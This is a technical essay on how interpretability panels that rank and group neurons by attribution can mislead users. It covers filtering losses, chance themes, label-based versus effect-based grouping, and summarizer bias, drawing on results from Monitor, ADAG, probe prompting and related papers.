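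The gradient seems to do better for neurons, though, which are what Monitor ranks. Zhang and Wang's correction for curvature reduced errors by 72% to 90% for attention heads but by only 2% to 7% for neurons measured after their nonlinearity, which is where Monitor measures them. They attribute the small gain to those neurons' effects already being nearly linear. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a later paper on larger models, mostly supports this. It includes tests on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 of them per layer. When the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, patching the 32 neurons with the largest estimates in a layer reduced the summed error to 1% of the summed effects. Reaching the same level when the model had to recall facts required patching 5,664 neurons.

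They also found a remedy that needs less computation. On a single prompt, many of the errors have the same sign, so exact measurements of a small representative sample show roughly how far to shift all the other estimates. With 256 measurements per layer, the error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used to check the largest estimates. This took one to two seconds per layer, which is probably too slow for every message but acceptable when someone wants to rely on a theme.

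These results may not carry over to a new kind of model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. In one of them, π0.5, the effects estimated by the gradient did not correlate significantly with the real ones (r = 0.089). Even a good match on individual neurons doesn't rule out the problem with backups, because the patching in these tests also changes one component at a time.

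### What the filters remove

After the ranking, Monitor uses a classifier that Transluce trained on about 1,000 hand-labelled examples to drop neurons judged to be syntactic, vague or too polysemantic. It then groups the rest and displays only groups with at least three neurons rated as similar in meaning.

Dropping neurons with vague labels can remove a neuron that has a precise function the labelling model failed to find. The Llama neuron that responds to fragments such as "ab" and "LAB" would probably be dropped under either its poor label about technical information, which looks vague, or an accurate one, which would look syntactic.

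The filters favor computation that resembles a topic, so the panel will show little of a model's reliance on grammar, a word's position or the shape of a token. In their work on neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce Llama-3.1-8B's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" almost perfectly when all others were held at their average activations. Many of those neurons presumably have grammatical labels. If a user asked why the model continued "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", Monitor's panel might show themes about sport and management and omit the neurons that tracked the singular subject.

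The three-neuron rule can also hide important neurons. Arora and colleagues found that changing the activation of a single neuron could make the model answer questions about state capitals with the state instead of its capital in most of their 50 examples. The neuron's label was about the word "is" in references to state capitals. A classifier could easily call that label syntactic and filter the neuron out. Even if it didn't, the neuron would appear in the panel only if there were two similar neurons to group it with.

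A cutoff on each neuron's contribution can remove computation that is spread across many neurons. With a cutoff of 0.5%, a thousand neurons that each contribute 0.1% of the output would all be dropped, although together they account for all of it. It is uncertain how much of a model's computation is this diffuse. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Starting from the final output, they repeatedly added the connection that carried the largest share of the signal into its destination. About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next token, but 1% recovered only 40% to 60% of the probability mass, and getting much further took roughly ten times as many. Their method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, and it treats a whole feed-forward layer at a token as one connection,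 so these percentages don't apply to neurons. Still, the results suggest that a short list may explain which answer was most likely better than it explains how likely the alternatives were.

Other causes never enter the ranking because they aren't active neurons. Ameisen and colleagues examined a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Their graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens following "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step went through attention. They also found "can't answer" features that the model suppresses when it recognizes a name. An answer can depend on these features being inactive, which a list of active units can't show. Monitor's list also omits both kinds of cause.

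### A toy panel

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that Monitor, in attribution mode, keeps the top 200 neurons for an answer about 9.8 and 9.11. To measure how much of the estimated effect reaches the user, add up the absolute attributions of the displayed neurons and divide by the total for all neurons:

$$\text{share shown} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{themes}} |A_i|}{\sum_{\text{all } i} |A_i|}$$

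| Step | Neurons left | Share of total attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 458,752 | 100% |
| Top 200 by attribution | 200 | 45% |
| After the relevance classifier | 80 | 16% |
| In groups of three or more | 46 | 10% |
| In groups rated as similar in meaning | 24 | 6% |
| Largest theme, "September 11 attacks" | 7 | 2.5% |

The classifier removes 120 neurons here, mostly ones for digits, punctuation and number formats. They carry 29% of the attribution, almost five times as much as everything the panel displays. The seven neurons in the largest theme, "September 11 attacks", may have excellent labels that agree perfectly, but a theme's coherence has nothing to do with its size. The theme looks like the main finding to the user because it makes up over 40% of what the panel displays.

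The share of attribution that the displayed themes cover depends on the denominator. They account for 6% of the total attribution but 13% of the attribution in the top 200, and a designer who wanted the panel to look good could report the second figure. The share also depends on whether attribution against the answer is subtracted from attribution in favor. If the neurons that favored the answer add up to 60 units and those that opposed it add up to 40, the net attribution is 20. A theme that contributes 2.5 units in favor is then 2.5% of the absolute total but 12.5% of the net. Both figures are legitimate, but the share of the absolute total is safer to display because the net share can exceed 100% or become meaningless when the two sides nearly cancel.

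The total used to calculate these shares is also an estimate. If two neurons can each compensate for the loss of the other, both may count as zero in the numerator and the denominator, so the formula can't show that they are missing.

In a real case with similar proportions, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons with high attribution for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, then picked out by hand 23 (9%) with "particularly meaningful descriptions". The count doesn't show what share of the attribution those 23 carried. But when they steered the six groups that these neurons formed, five changed the model's top prediction, so a small selection chosen for its labels can still contain real causes of the model's output.

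### Published figures for the unexplained part

Ameisen and colleagues report how much their graphs leave out. They replace a model's feed-forward layers with features and represent whatever the features fail to reproduce as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. In one representative graph for an 18-layer model, built with ten million features, the completeness score was 0.80, so about 80% of the input to the important nodes came from nodes other than error nodes. The stricter replacement score, which counts only influence on the output that they could trace all the way back to the prompt, was 0.61.

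Full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, pruning had this effect:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 27 nodes that still accounts for 58% is a fairly good compromise. But the simplified diagrams in the paper show only parts of the pruned graphs, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much those parts explain. They say the diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as one for "this is a math problem". Monitor's classifier does something similar automatically.

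On some prompts, the graphs explain far less. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model an obfuscated request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Someone who uses a panel to look for misuse will often see strange prompts like this one.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) comes closest to the toy panel. It examined the point where a model is about to name the person who received an object. All the features together explained 99.7% of the variance in the model's activations there, while the fifteen features interpreted as carrying information about the names explained 30.7%. The remaining variance isn't necessarily relevant to the name, because the activations encode much else about the text. But a reader who saw the fifteen features described next to the 99.7% figure would badly overestimate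 how much those features explain.

Even the figure for a full set of features can be misleading. In some models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance in the activations, and a sparse autoencoder gets most of its score by reproducing that direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates it from the rest, which the paper calls content. If the direction holds a fraction $w_1$ of the variance, then

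$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of content}}{\text{unexplained share of everything}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the features explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content unexplained. The usual score therefore understated the error by a factor of about 890.

These percentages are not interchangeable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that researchers use the name "dark matter" for several different quantities. Features for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its middle-layer activations. That figure describes what the model's internal state contains and is different from completeness, which describes what led to an output. Neither gives the share of attribution that Monitor displays, which a builder has to measure for each prompt.

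### Why filter, and what to show

Commas, line breaks and word fragments could fill the top of an unfiltered list, and most users would give up before reaching anything surprising. Transluce built Monitor to surface unexpected cues, not to explain the full computation. A theme with 2.5% of the attribution can serve that purpose if it suggests an experiment that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

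A theme with a small share can also decide the answer when two answers are almost tied, because it shifts their scores slightly while far larger contributions raise both equally. Leaving out the parts that any similar prompt would activate is therefore often reasonable. Ameisen and colleagues suggest doing this systematically, by comparing a family of prompts and setting aside the features present in all of them. On a question about decimals, this would remove the neurons that respond to any number and keep those that respond differently to 9.11 and 9.12. This method would fit the user's question better than a fixed classifier does.

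Filtering becomes misleading when the interface hides how much it removed. A panel can fix this with one line under the themes. In the toy example, the line would show that the themes carry 6% of the estimated effect, neurons below the cutoff 55%, neurons hidden by the classifier 29%, neurons without a large enough group 6%, and groups rated as too dissimilar 4%. This breakdown is more useful than a single total because each part suggests a different next step. If the classifier hid a large share, the user should switch it off and look at the hidden neurons. No short list will explain the answer if a large share fell below the cutoff.

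Some tools already report figures of this kind. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a pipeline that reports how much of each graph the labels cover, along with replacement and completeness scores from Neuronpedia. Monitor could do something similar in attribution mode with little extra computation, since it already has the attributions. In activation mode, the user would first have to choose an output token, and Monitor would have to run one backward pass. Without that step, the panel should include a clear note that Monitor hasn't estimated any effect on the answer.

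## Checking how the neurons were grouped

How strongly the agreement among a theme's labels counts as evidence also depends on how the tool grouped the neurons. Monitor groups neurons by the wording of their labels, so the labels in a group always have similar wording. Some newer tools compare what the neurons do instead.

### Grouping by wording

Monitor shortens each label and uses a text embedding model to turn the short version into a vector. It then compares two labels by the cosine similarity of their vectors $u$ and $v$, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge:

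$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

Monitor forms groups using average-linkage hierarchical clustering. Each label starts as its own group. At each step, the algorithm merges the two groups with the highest average similarity, calculated over every pair with one label from each group. It stops when no two groups reach an average similarity of 0.6.

Because the rule uses averages, a group can contain labels that aren't similar enough to merge on their own. In an invented example, "terrorist attacks" and "hijacked planes" have a similarity of 0.80, "hijacked planes" and "aviation accidents" have 0.75, and "terrorist attacks" and "aviation accidents" have 0.50. The first pair merges, and "aviation accidents" then joins because its average similarity to the pair is 0.625. Whether two neurons end up in the same group can therefore depend on a third. If the "hijacked planes" neuron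 had just missed the cutoff for the list, the other two would have stayed apart.

A bigger problem is that this method groups neurons by their labels, and two neurons with similar labels can have opposite effects. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, found a clear example in GPT-2 Large. They amplified the neurons specific to one day of the week and measured the change in the logit of each day's name. The Wednesday neurons raised the logit of "Wednesday" by 2.5 and lowered those of the other six days by 2.7 to 4.3. The neurons for the other days followed much the same pattern, and across all seven sets, only two of the 42 effects on other days were not decreases. A separate group of neurons, shared by all seven days, raised every day's logit by 4.7 to 6.0.

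A labelling model would probably describe most of these neurons as responding to days of the week, and Monitor would then put them in one theme. If the effects of the seven day-specific sets added up, which they may not, amplifying all seven would lower every day's logit by 4.5 to 9.7. A user who saw the theme "days of the week" would naturally expect amplifying it to raise those logits.

Units often seem to promote something different from what activates them. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared the two for 215 sparse autoencoder features that had well-supported descriptions of both. Only 29% responded to and promoted the same core concept. The study covered features rather than neurons and left out those that were hard to describe, so the share could be quite different in Monitor. Still, similar labels are at best evidence that neurons respond to similar inputs.

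Grouping by wording can also separate units that work together. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a feature that fires on "is" in the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. On similar prompts it fired on "is", "the" and "as", most strongly just before the word "capital", and it seems to promote that word. A label based on where the feature fires might mention only common function words, and Monitor would then be unlikely to group it with neurons about capital cities.

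There is a cheap partial fix. In attribution mode, Monitor already has the sign of each neuron's estimated effect, so the panel could split each theme into neurons that favored the chosen token and neurons that opposed it. (Patel and colleagues tell their grouping model to keep features that promote a concept apart from those that suppress it.)

### Themes that appear by chance

A tool that looks for similar labels will find some in almost any large collection. When Transluce searched its database for keywords related to the Bible, it found 3,990 entries among about 917,500 labels. If a panel drew 500 labels at random, the expected number about the Bible would be

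$$\lambda = 500 \times \frac{3{,}990}{917{,}504} \approx 2.17.$$

The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives the chance of drawing the three that Monitor needs for a theme:

$$P(\text{3 or more}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.37.$$

So a random draw would contain enough labels for a Bible theme more than a third of the time.

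This calculation is a rough baseline. The figure of 500 labels is illustrative and strongly affects the result: the chance is 6% with 200 labels and 81% with 1,000. Some trios would also fail the similarity threshold, since "Gutenberg's printing press" and "names of Hebrew prophets" could both turn up in a search for the Bible without being much alike. Finally, the neurons active on a real prompt are not drawn at random, because they respond to something in the text. A shared theme can therefore be more meaningful than the baseline suggests, but it can also be false if several neurons share the same ambiguity.

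The Bible is also only one of many topics that could have appeared. The table assumes that every label belongs to exactly one topic and that all topics are the same size. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but the table still gives a sense of scale.

| Labels per topic | Number of topics | Chance of 3 or more in 500 | Expected chance themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,990 | 230 | 37% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 918 | 1.8% | 17 |
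| 400 | 2,294 | 0.15% | 3.4 |

Even with narrow topics, a panel would show about three meaningless themes. The similarity threshold would remove some of them, but it would have to be very strict to remove nearly all.

The number of possible themes matters most when nobody predicted the one that appears. Suppose a researcher suspects in advance that a prompt activates one particular topic of 400 labels, and gives this a 5% chance of being true. If it is true, the panel shows the theme 90% of the time. When the theme appears, the probability rises to about 97%, because that exact theme would rarely appear by chance. (For a topic as common as the Bible, the same reasoning raises 5% to only 11%.)

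Now suppose the researcher reads the panel with no particular topic in mind, as people mostly do. If exactly one of the 2,294 topics is really active, the panel shows on average 0.9 true themes and 3.4 that appear by chance, so any given theme has only about a 21% chance of being the true one. The labels could be exactly the same as when the researcher has a particular topic in mind.

A large theme isn't necessarily better evidence than a small one. Seven Bible labels among 500 is about three times the expected number, but with 230 topics of that size, at least one would reach seven by chance in about 80% of panels. Three labels from a topic with only 40 in the whole database is about 140 times the expected number. Even allowing for some 23,000 topics of that size, three labels from the same one would appear by chance in only about 4% of panels. Monitor shows users how many neurons are in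 a theme but not how many to expect by chance, so the seven labels look like stronger evidence than the three.

Biologists have long had the same problem with genes. An experiment often leaves them with a list of several hundred genes, which they test against a library of known gene sets to learn which biological processes the genes have in common. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026) reports a simulation that ran this test on lists of 1,000 randomly chosen genes. On average, 10.4 processes per list were "significant" at the 0.01 level. Correcting for the number of processes tested reduced the average to 0.02.

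Besides the correction, the test needs the right background, meaning the genes that could have made it onto the list. On one real dataset, using all known genes instead of only the detectable ones added 601 false positives to the 207 processes found with the correct background. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, examined 186 articles and found that 95% of the analyses based on such lists either lacked an appropriate background or didn't describe one. They also found that 43% of analyses didn't correct for multiple tests.

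The background for a theme panel is the set of labels that could have passed the filters. Suppose Monitor starts with 500 neurons and its classifier drops 300, none of them about the Bible. The chance of a Bible trio is still 37%. Comparing the remaining 200 neurons with the full database would give 6%, which is too low because the classifier removed mostly labels without a clear topic, making every topic more common among the rest.

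A builder can check the grouping without a formula. The simplest check is to run the grouping step on random sets of labels that passed the classifier, matched to the real set in number and layer, and count the themes. If random sets produce eight themes on average and the real prompt produces ten, most of the ten are probably noise. A second check is to run the panel on a few hundred unrelated conversations and record how often each theme appears. A Bible theme that appears in a third of them is weak evidence about the current prompt, whatever the reason.

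*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for comparisons like these across the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people and found "significant" activity because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. In a similar example from the paper, uncorrected tests on a randomly initialized language model found internal components that correlated with whether a film review was positive. It also warns that some false findings survive the correction, because the effect is larger than chance but no larger than in a network that has learned nothing.

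Similarly, comparing a group with random sets of neurons can show that the group isn't an accident, but not that its labels are right. Neurons that share an ambiguity will form a theme far more reliably than random neurons, even if their labels are wrong.

### Grouping by effect

ADAG groups neurons by their inputs and effects instead of their labels, and it uses a set of related prompts instead of a single conversation. Arora and colleagues compute two lists of numbers for each neuron on each prompt:

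$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th token of the prompt, and $y_j$ is the logit of the $j$-th candidate for the next token. The first list, the input attribution, estimates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation. The second, the output contribution, estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each top candidate.

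The next step compares two neurons. ADAG takes the cosine similarity $a$ of their input lists and the cosine similarity $c$ of their output lists, replaces negative values with zero, and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. For two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If two neurons push the output in opposite directions, $c$ is zero and so is $s$, no matter how similar their inputs are. ADAG averages $s$ over all the prompts where both neurons matter enough to be in the circuit.

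The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the neurons as a network with links of strength $s$ and looks for places to cut it where the links are weak. If $S$ is the table of all similarities and $D$ is a diagonal table with each neuron's total similarity to all the others, the algorithm computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

and finds the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron $k$ coordinates that place strongly linked neurons close together. A standard method, k-means, then sorts the neurons into $k$ groups by those coordinates.

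Arora and colleagues tested this on questions about state capitals. They measured the share of neuron pairs within a group that had opposite effects on every candidate output token. They also measured cohesion with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when neurons are more similar to their own group than to the nearest other group.

| Method | Opposing pairs, 16 groups | Opposing pairs, 64 groups | Silhouette, 16 groups | Silhouette, 64 groups |
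|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| ADAG without dividing by $D$ | 1.3% | 11.7% | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| K-means | 14.4% | 10.3% | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| Ward clustering | 14.6% | 12.4% | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Standard spectral clustering | 20.2% | 22.5% | −0.17 | −0.18 |

The last three methods used the same input and output lists as ADAG, simply joined together, and still mixed opposing neurons in 10% to 23% of pairs. So having the right information about each neuron isn't enough. The second row shows that the harmonic mean isn't enough either. Without the division by $D$, the groups become very uneven in size, and a huge group can include neurons that have little in common.

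The comparison doesn't include grouping by labels, but Monitor's groups could easily mix opposing neurons at least as often as the standard methods did. ADAG's results include the kind of pair that grouping by labels would mix together. Two of its groups are described as responding to the word "Answer", but one promotes the names of states while the other suppresses correct answers.

Input attribution can also show why a neuron fires, while exemplars sometimes show only the word where it fires. Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama and traced their strongest activations back to earlier tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. Two neurons that both fire on "pills" may depend on quite different earlier parts of the conversation, and a labelling model that focuses on the highlighted word will tend to miss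 this. However, the measurement leaves out the start-of-text marker, which received most of the attribution in later layers.

ADAG can also describe a group without using its neurons' labels. One language model describes the group's average input list, and another describes its average output list. Each description gets a simulation score, as Transluce's labels do. For eight groups that researchers had put together by hand, ADAG's input descriptions scored 0.774 on average, compared with 0.779 for a human expert's. Its output descriptions averaged 0.812, compared with 0.648 for the expert's.

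The machine's lead on outputs is probably somewhat inflated. Its scores are the best of 20 attempts as judged by the simulator, and the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the output descriptions and made the predictions from them. The machine also had some weak cases that don't show in the averages. For the group that promotes "Austin", its input description scored 0.437, compared with 0.665 for the human's.

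### What grouping by effect leaves open

Someone still has to choose the number of groups. Arora and colleagues set it by hand, using 20 for a set of medical prompts, 64 for the state capitals and 256 for addition. The algorithm returns this number of groups even if the neurons don't naturally form that many, and it assigns every neuron in the circuit to a group. Monitor's threshold, by contrast, allows a neuron to remain on its own.

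The silhouette scores suggest that the groups are not very distinct. A score of 0.19 means roughly that a typical neuron is 19% closer to its own group than to the nearest other group, and with 16 groups it is only 7% closer. ADAG probably separates neurons that promote an answer from those that oppose it, but many of the finer boundaries could move with a different number of groups. Some alternatives in the same tests had higher silhouette scores, up to 0.27, but they also had more opposing pairs and very uneven group sizes.

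Putting each neuron in only one group may not suit how models work. In the weekday example, the core neurons take part in all seven days, so assigning them to one day would be wrong. Shafran and colleagues split the table of activations into patterns of neurons that fire together and the strength of each pattern at each token. A neuron can belong to several patterns. In tests on Llama and Gemma, amplifying these patterns steered the text towards the intended concept better than sparse autoencoder features did. But the method needs activations from a large body of text, and they tested it with at most a few hundred patterns per layer, so it may miss concepts that are rare or very specific.

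ADAG would also be harder to trust on a single conversation. With only one prompt, it would compare outputs on five candidate tokens. For random lists of five numbers centred on zero, cosine similarity has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so unrelated neurons would often look alike. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but a user who asks about one strange answer usually has no set of related prompts.

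A language model still writes each group's name, and some of the descriptions it works from are poor. The input description of one group in the state capitals circuit begins with the nonsense word "mustacheardownloader", and the description for a group about Dallas and Texas gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location. Two tables in the appendix give different names to what appear to be the same groups. Group 0 is "western state capitals" in one and "Montana capitals" in the other, and group 39 is either "small state names" or "Delaware Wyoming". Silencing some of ADAG's groups changes the model's answer, which is evidence about the neurons but doesn't show which name is right.

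### Grouping by responses to new prompts

Probe prompting, the method of Birardi and Paulo, tests each feature on new text before grouping it. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five short probes with similar structure but different content. One probe for the question about Dallas is "A state in the United States is Texas". The tool records where each feature fires most strongly on every probe, then uses fixed rules to assign the feature one of four roles. For example, a feature that always fires on "Texas" is a detector for that word, while one in a later layer that fires on "is" just before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". The tool then groups features that have the same role and name.

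The names come from words in the probes, so no summarizer can embellish them, and a user can trace each assignment to a rule. The rules are somewhat arbitrary, because they define four roles while clustering algorithms found between 8 and 13 natural types in the same measurements. However, moving any of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features.

To check the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another in Gemma-2-2B. They suppressed the features grouped under one state, city and capital, amplified those of another, and checked whether the model now gave the second capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Using random features matched in number and layer worked for 0.7%, and using the features with the most influence on the output worked for 4.2%. The 72.8% is generous because it counts the best of seven combinations of groups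 for each pair. The best single combination worked for 43.6%, still far above both controls. The method did about as well on book authors (77.8%) but much worse on painters' first names (18.9%).

For the swaps towards Austin, they also used 22 features that a person had selected and sorted into named groups, and these worked for 38 of 49 states. As a control, they kept the same features but shuffled the names, and none of the swaps worked. The choice of features alone therefore can't explain the result.

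Probe prompting would suit the question about 9.8 and 9.11. A builder could test the neurons in the "September 11 attacks" theme on a price of $9.11, version 9.11 of a program, and a sentence about the attacks that contains no digits. Neurons that fire on the first two but not the third belong in a group about numbers, regardless of their labels. Birardi and Paulo tested only features and only two-step factual questions, but they expect the approach to work for neurons too. It took 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one modest GPU, including the time to build the graph, so it is better suited to checking a theme someone wants to rely on than to running on every message. The probes also cover only the concepts that the language model included, so they may miss an unexpected cause of a strange answer.

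## Checking what the summarizer added

Users see only the phrase that a language model wrote to describe a group of neurons. Language models can easily suggest a shared theme for a list, even when its items don't have one. How much the phrase reflects the neurons depends mostly on what else the summarizer received and whether it was allowed to leave the group unnamed.

### What the summarizer receives

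Monitor's summarizer receives only the short labels in a group, not the conversation. If it writes "September 11 attacks", it can't have taken the phrase from the user's question, so any connection between the name and the question came through the labels. But labels can be ambiguous without the question. The single word "capital", for example, could mean a seat of government or money.

By contrast, Patel and colleagues also give their summarizer, GPT-5 mini, the prompt and the most likely next tokens. They include the prompt even in the earlier step, when GPT-5 mini labels each feature of the examined model, Gemma-2-2B, but they tell it to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguity and not as proof.

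GPT-5 mini has enough general knowledge to produce plausible group names without using the features. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the prediction "Austin", it could produce "Dallas", "Texas" and "state capitals" from the text alone. A group with one of these names would look right even if its features didn't support the name.

A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter whether a summarizer sees the prompt and answer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model represents some concept on a prompt. A summarizer that receives only labels names the concept 90% of the time when the model represents it and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If this summarizer names the concept, the probability that the model represents it rises to 82%. A second summarizer also receives the prompt and the answer, which make the concept an obvious guess, so it names the concept 95%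 of the time when the model represents it and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If this one names the concept, the probability rises to only 32%. The second summarizer misses fewer real concepts and would probably please users more, but the concepts it names are much weaker evidence of what the model represents.

The wording of the request also matters, because "Name the theme these labels share" implies that there is one. If the instructions don't let the summarizer decline, it will still name a theme for seven unrelated labels, probably something broad like "events and communication", and a reader can't tell this name from one that the labels support.

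### Instructions that favor a tidy story

GPT-5 mini groups the features in three passes. It first groups the 50 with the most influence on the output, then assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally cleans up the result. Patel and colleagues published the full instructions, which is helpful because they contain most of the editorial decisions.

The stated goal is "a cohesive attribution graph" that brings out the prompt's main intent and meaning. Each group should feel connected to at least one other. Prepositions, punctuation and other grammatical patterns go in a category called "Ungrouped". The final pass breaks up any group that still describes sentence structure and drops any group with no clear connection to the prompt or the predicted answer.

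These rules work well for tracing how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, but much less well for investigating a strange answer, because the cause may have no sensible connection to the question.

The rule about word senses is the clearest example. According to the instructions, each word in the prompt has only one sense. If features for another sense appear, such as musical notes on a prompt about taking notes, the final pass merges them into a catch-all group with "(general)" in its name. On the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the date is another sense of "9.11", so a group about the September 11 attacks could become "9.11 (general)", which would hide the confusion the user was looking for.

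Other instructions pull against this tidiness. The names have to come from the members' labels and not from the prompt or the output. The final pass should keep groups that stand for a competing answer, like a wrong language when the prompt asks about a language. GPT-5 mini also has a real way to decline, since the instructions say that leaving a feature ungrouped isn't a failure. (For borderline features, though, another line recommends a plausible existing group over "Ungrouped".)

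Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 mini follows the rule about names. Patel and colleagues ran the same procedure on Gemma's raw neurons with the same 100 questions about capitals. The procedure placed only 21.6% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60.2% of the features. On the question about the state containing Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but none among the neurons. GPT-5 mini had the same prompt both times and could surely have identified Vermont as Burlington's state, yet it didn't make up a Vermont group for the neurons. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and nobody has measured how often the rule fails.

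### What the detection scores measure

Patel and colleagues compared the method's groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs that people had annotated by hand, scoring both sets in two ways. In feature detection, a judge model reads a description of a group and must pick which of ten feature labels belongs to it. In text detection, the judge reads ten excerpts and must pick the five that activate the group's features.

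| Groups | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | n/a | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | n/a | 10% | 50% |

The most striking gap, 93.4% against 66.6%, is between groups of very different sizes. The groups from the top 50 or 100 features are closer in size to the human groups and lead them by 14 to 17 points instead of 27.

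Feature detection also compares machine-written descriptions with machine-written labels. If a label wrongly says a feature is about Texas, the group's description will mention Texas too, and the judge will match them. The score measures only whether the description agrees with the labels, so both can be wrong about the model and still score well.

The wrong options matter as well. They come from features in the same graph that the grouper left ungrouped. If GPT-5 mini has gone through the whole graph and collected every feature that sounds like Texas, hardly any Texas features remain to serve as wrong options. A grouper that stops early leaves many lookalikes behind. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the leftover features would fit the description as well as the right one does, and the judge picks at random among those that fit. With nine wrong options, its expected accuracy is

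$$\frac{1 - (1-q)^{10}}{10q}.$$

This gives 80% if $q$ is 5% and 94% if $q$ is 1.5%. A small drop in $q$ could therefore explain the whole jump from about 82% to 93.4% when GPT-5 mini groups all the features, even if the groups were no better.

It explains less of the gap between people and GPT-5 mini on the top 50 features, because both left most of the graph ungrouped. People may group features by their role in the computation, even when the labels sound different, which would lower their feature detection scores.

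Design choices like these can change a score substantially. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), GPT-4.1 had to find the intruder among five sentences, four of which came from the same cluster. On the same clusters, it succeeded 94.6% of the time in the easiest version and 72.4% in the hardest. Taking the intruder from the nearest cluster instead of a random one lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 5 points. Most of the drop came from choosing the four cluster members at random instead of using the most typical ones. A builder who reports such a score should therefore test ordinary members of a cluster as well as its most typical ones, and try wrong options from neighboring clusters.

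To treat every group alike, Patel and colleagues had a model write a new description of each one from its members' labels, and they scored that description instead of the short name that users read. GPT-5 mini saw the prompt when it wrote the name, so the scores can't show whether the name took anything from the prompt. The description was also written from the same features that the judge then had to recognize, so it could simply repeat a distinctive detail. That probably explains why random groups score 22.1% when guessing gives 10%. Writing the description from all members but one, then testing it on the one left out, would fix this.

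Text detection is the better test because it uses real excerpts. It shows that GPT-5 mini's groups are about as coherent as human ones, even when the judge changes. The pipeline scored 81.3% and people scored 81.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, compared with 70.9% and 72.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The pipeline loses its small lead with both judges, but the scores remain close. However, the excerpts come from a general collection of text, so the test doesn't check that a group fits the prompt the user typed.

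### High scores on uninformative groups

On the questions about capitals, GPT-5 mini found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 cases. In two of the other three, the graph had suitable features that it didn't group, and in the third the graph had none. This is a strong result for recall but weaker evidence against invention, because the missing step is easy to guess from each prompt. The steering tests on these groups are better evidence against it.

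Arithmetic gave a very different result. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two parallel routes, one that works out the last digit exactly and another that estimates the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts to see whether the groups would show these routes. A judge model sorted the 1,885 group names by type:

| Type of name | Groups | Share |
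|---|---|---|
| Surface tokens, such as a particular digit | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Other | 103 | 5% |

One graph for 60 + 90 included groups called "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'". Yet on a sample of 20 arithmetic graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything meaningful. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, a panel could easily show several accurate, coherent themes about digits without showing how the model compared the two numbers.

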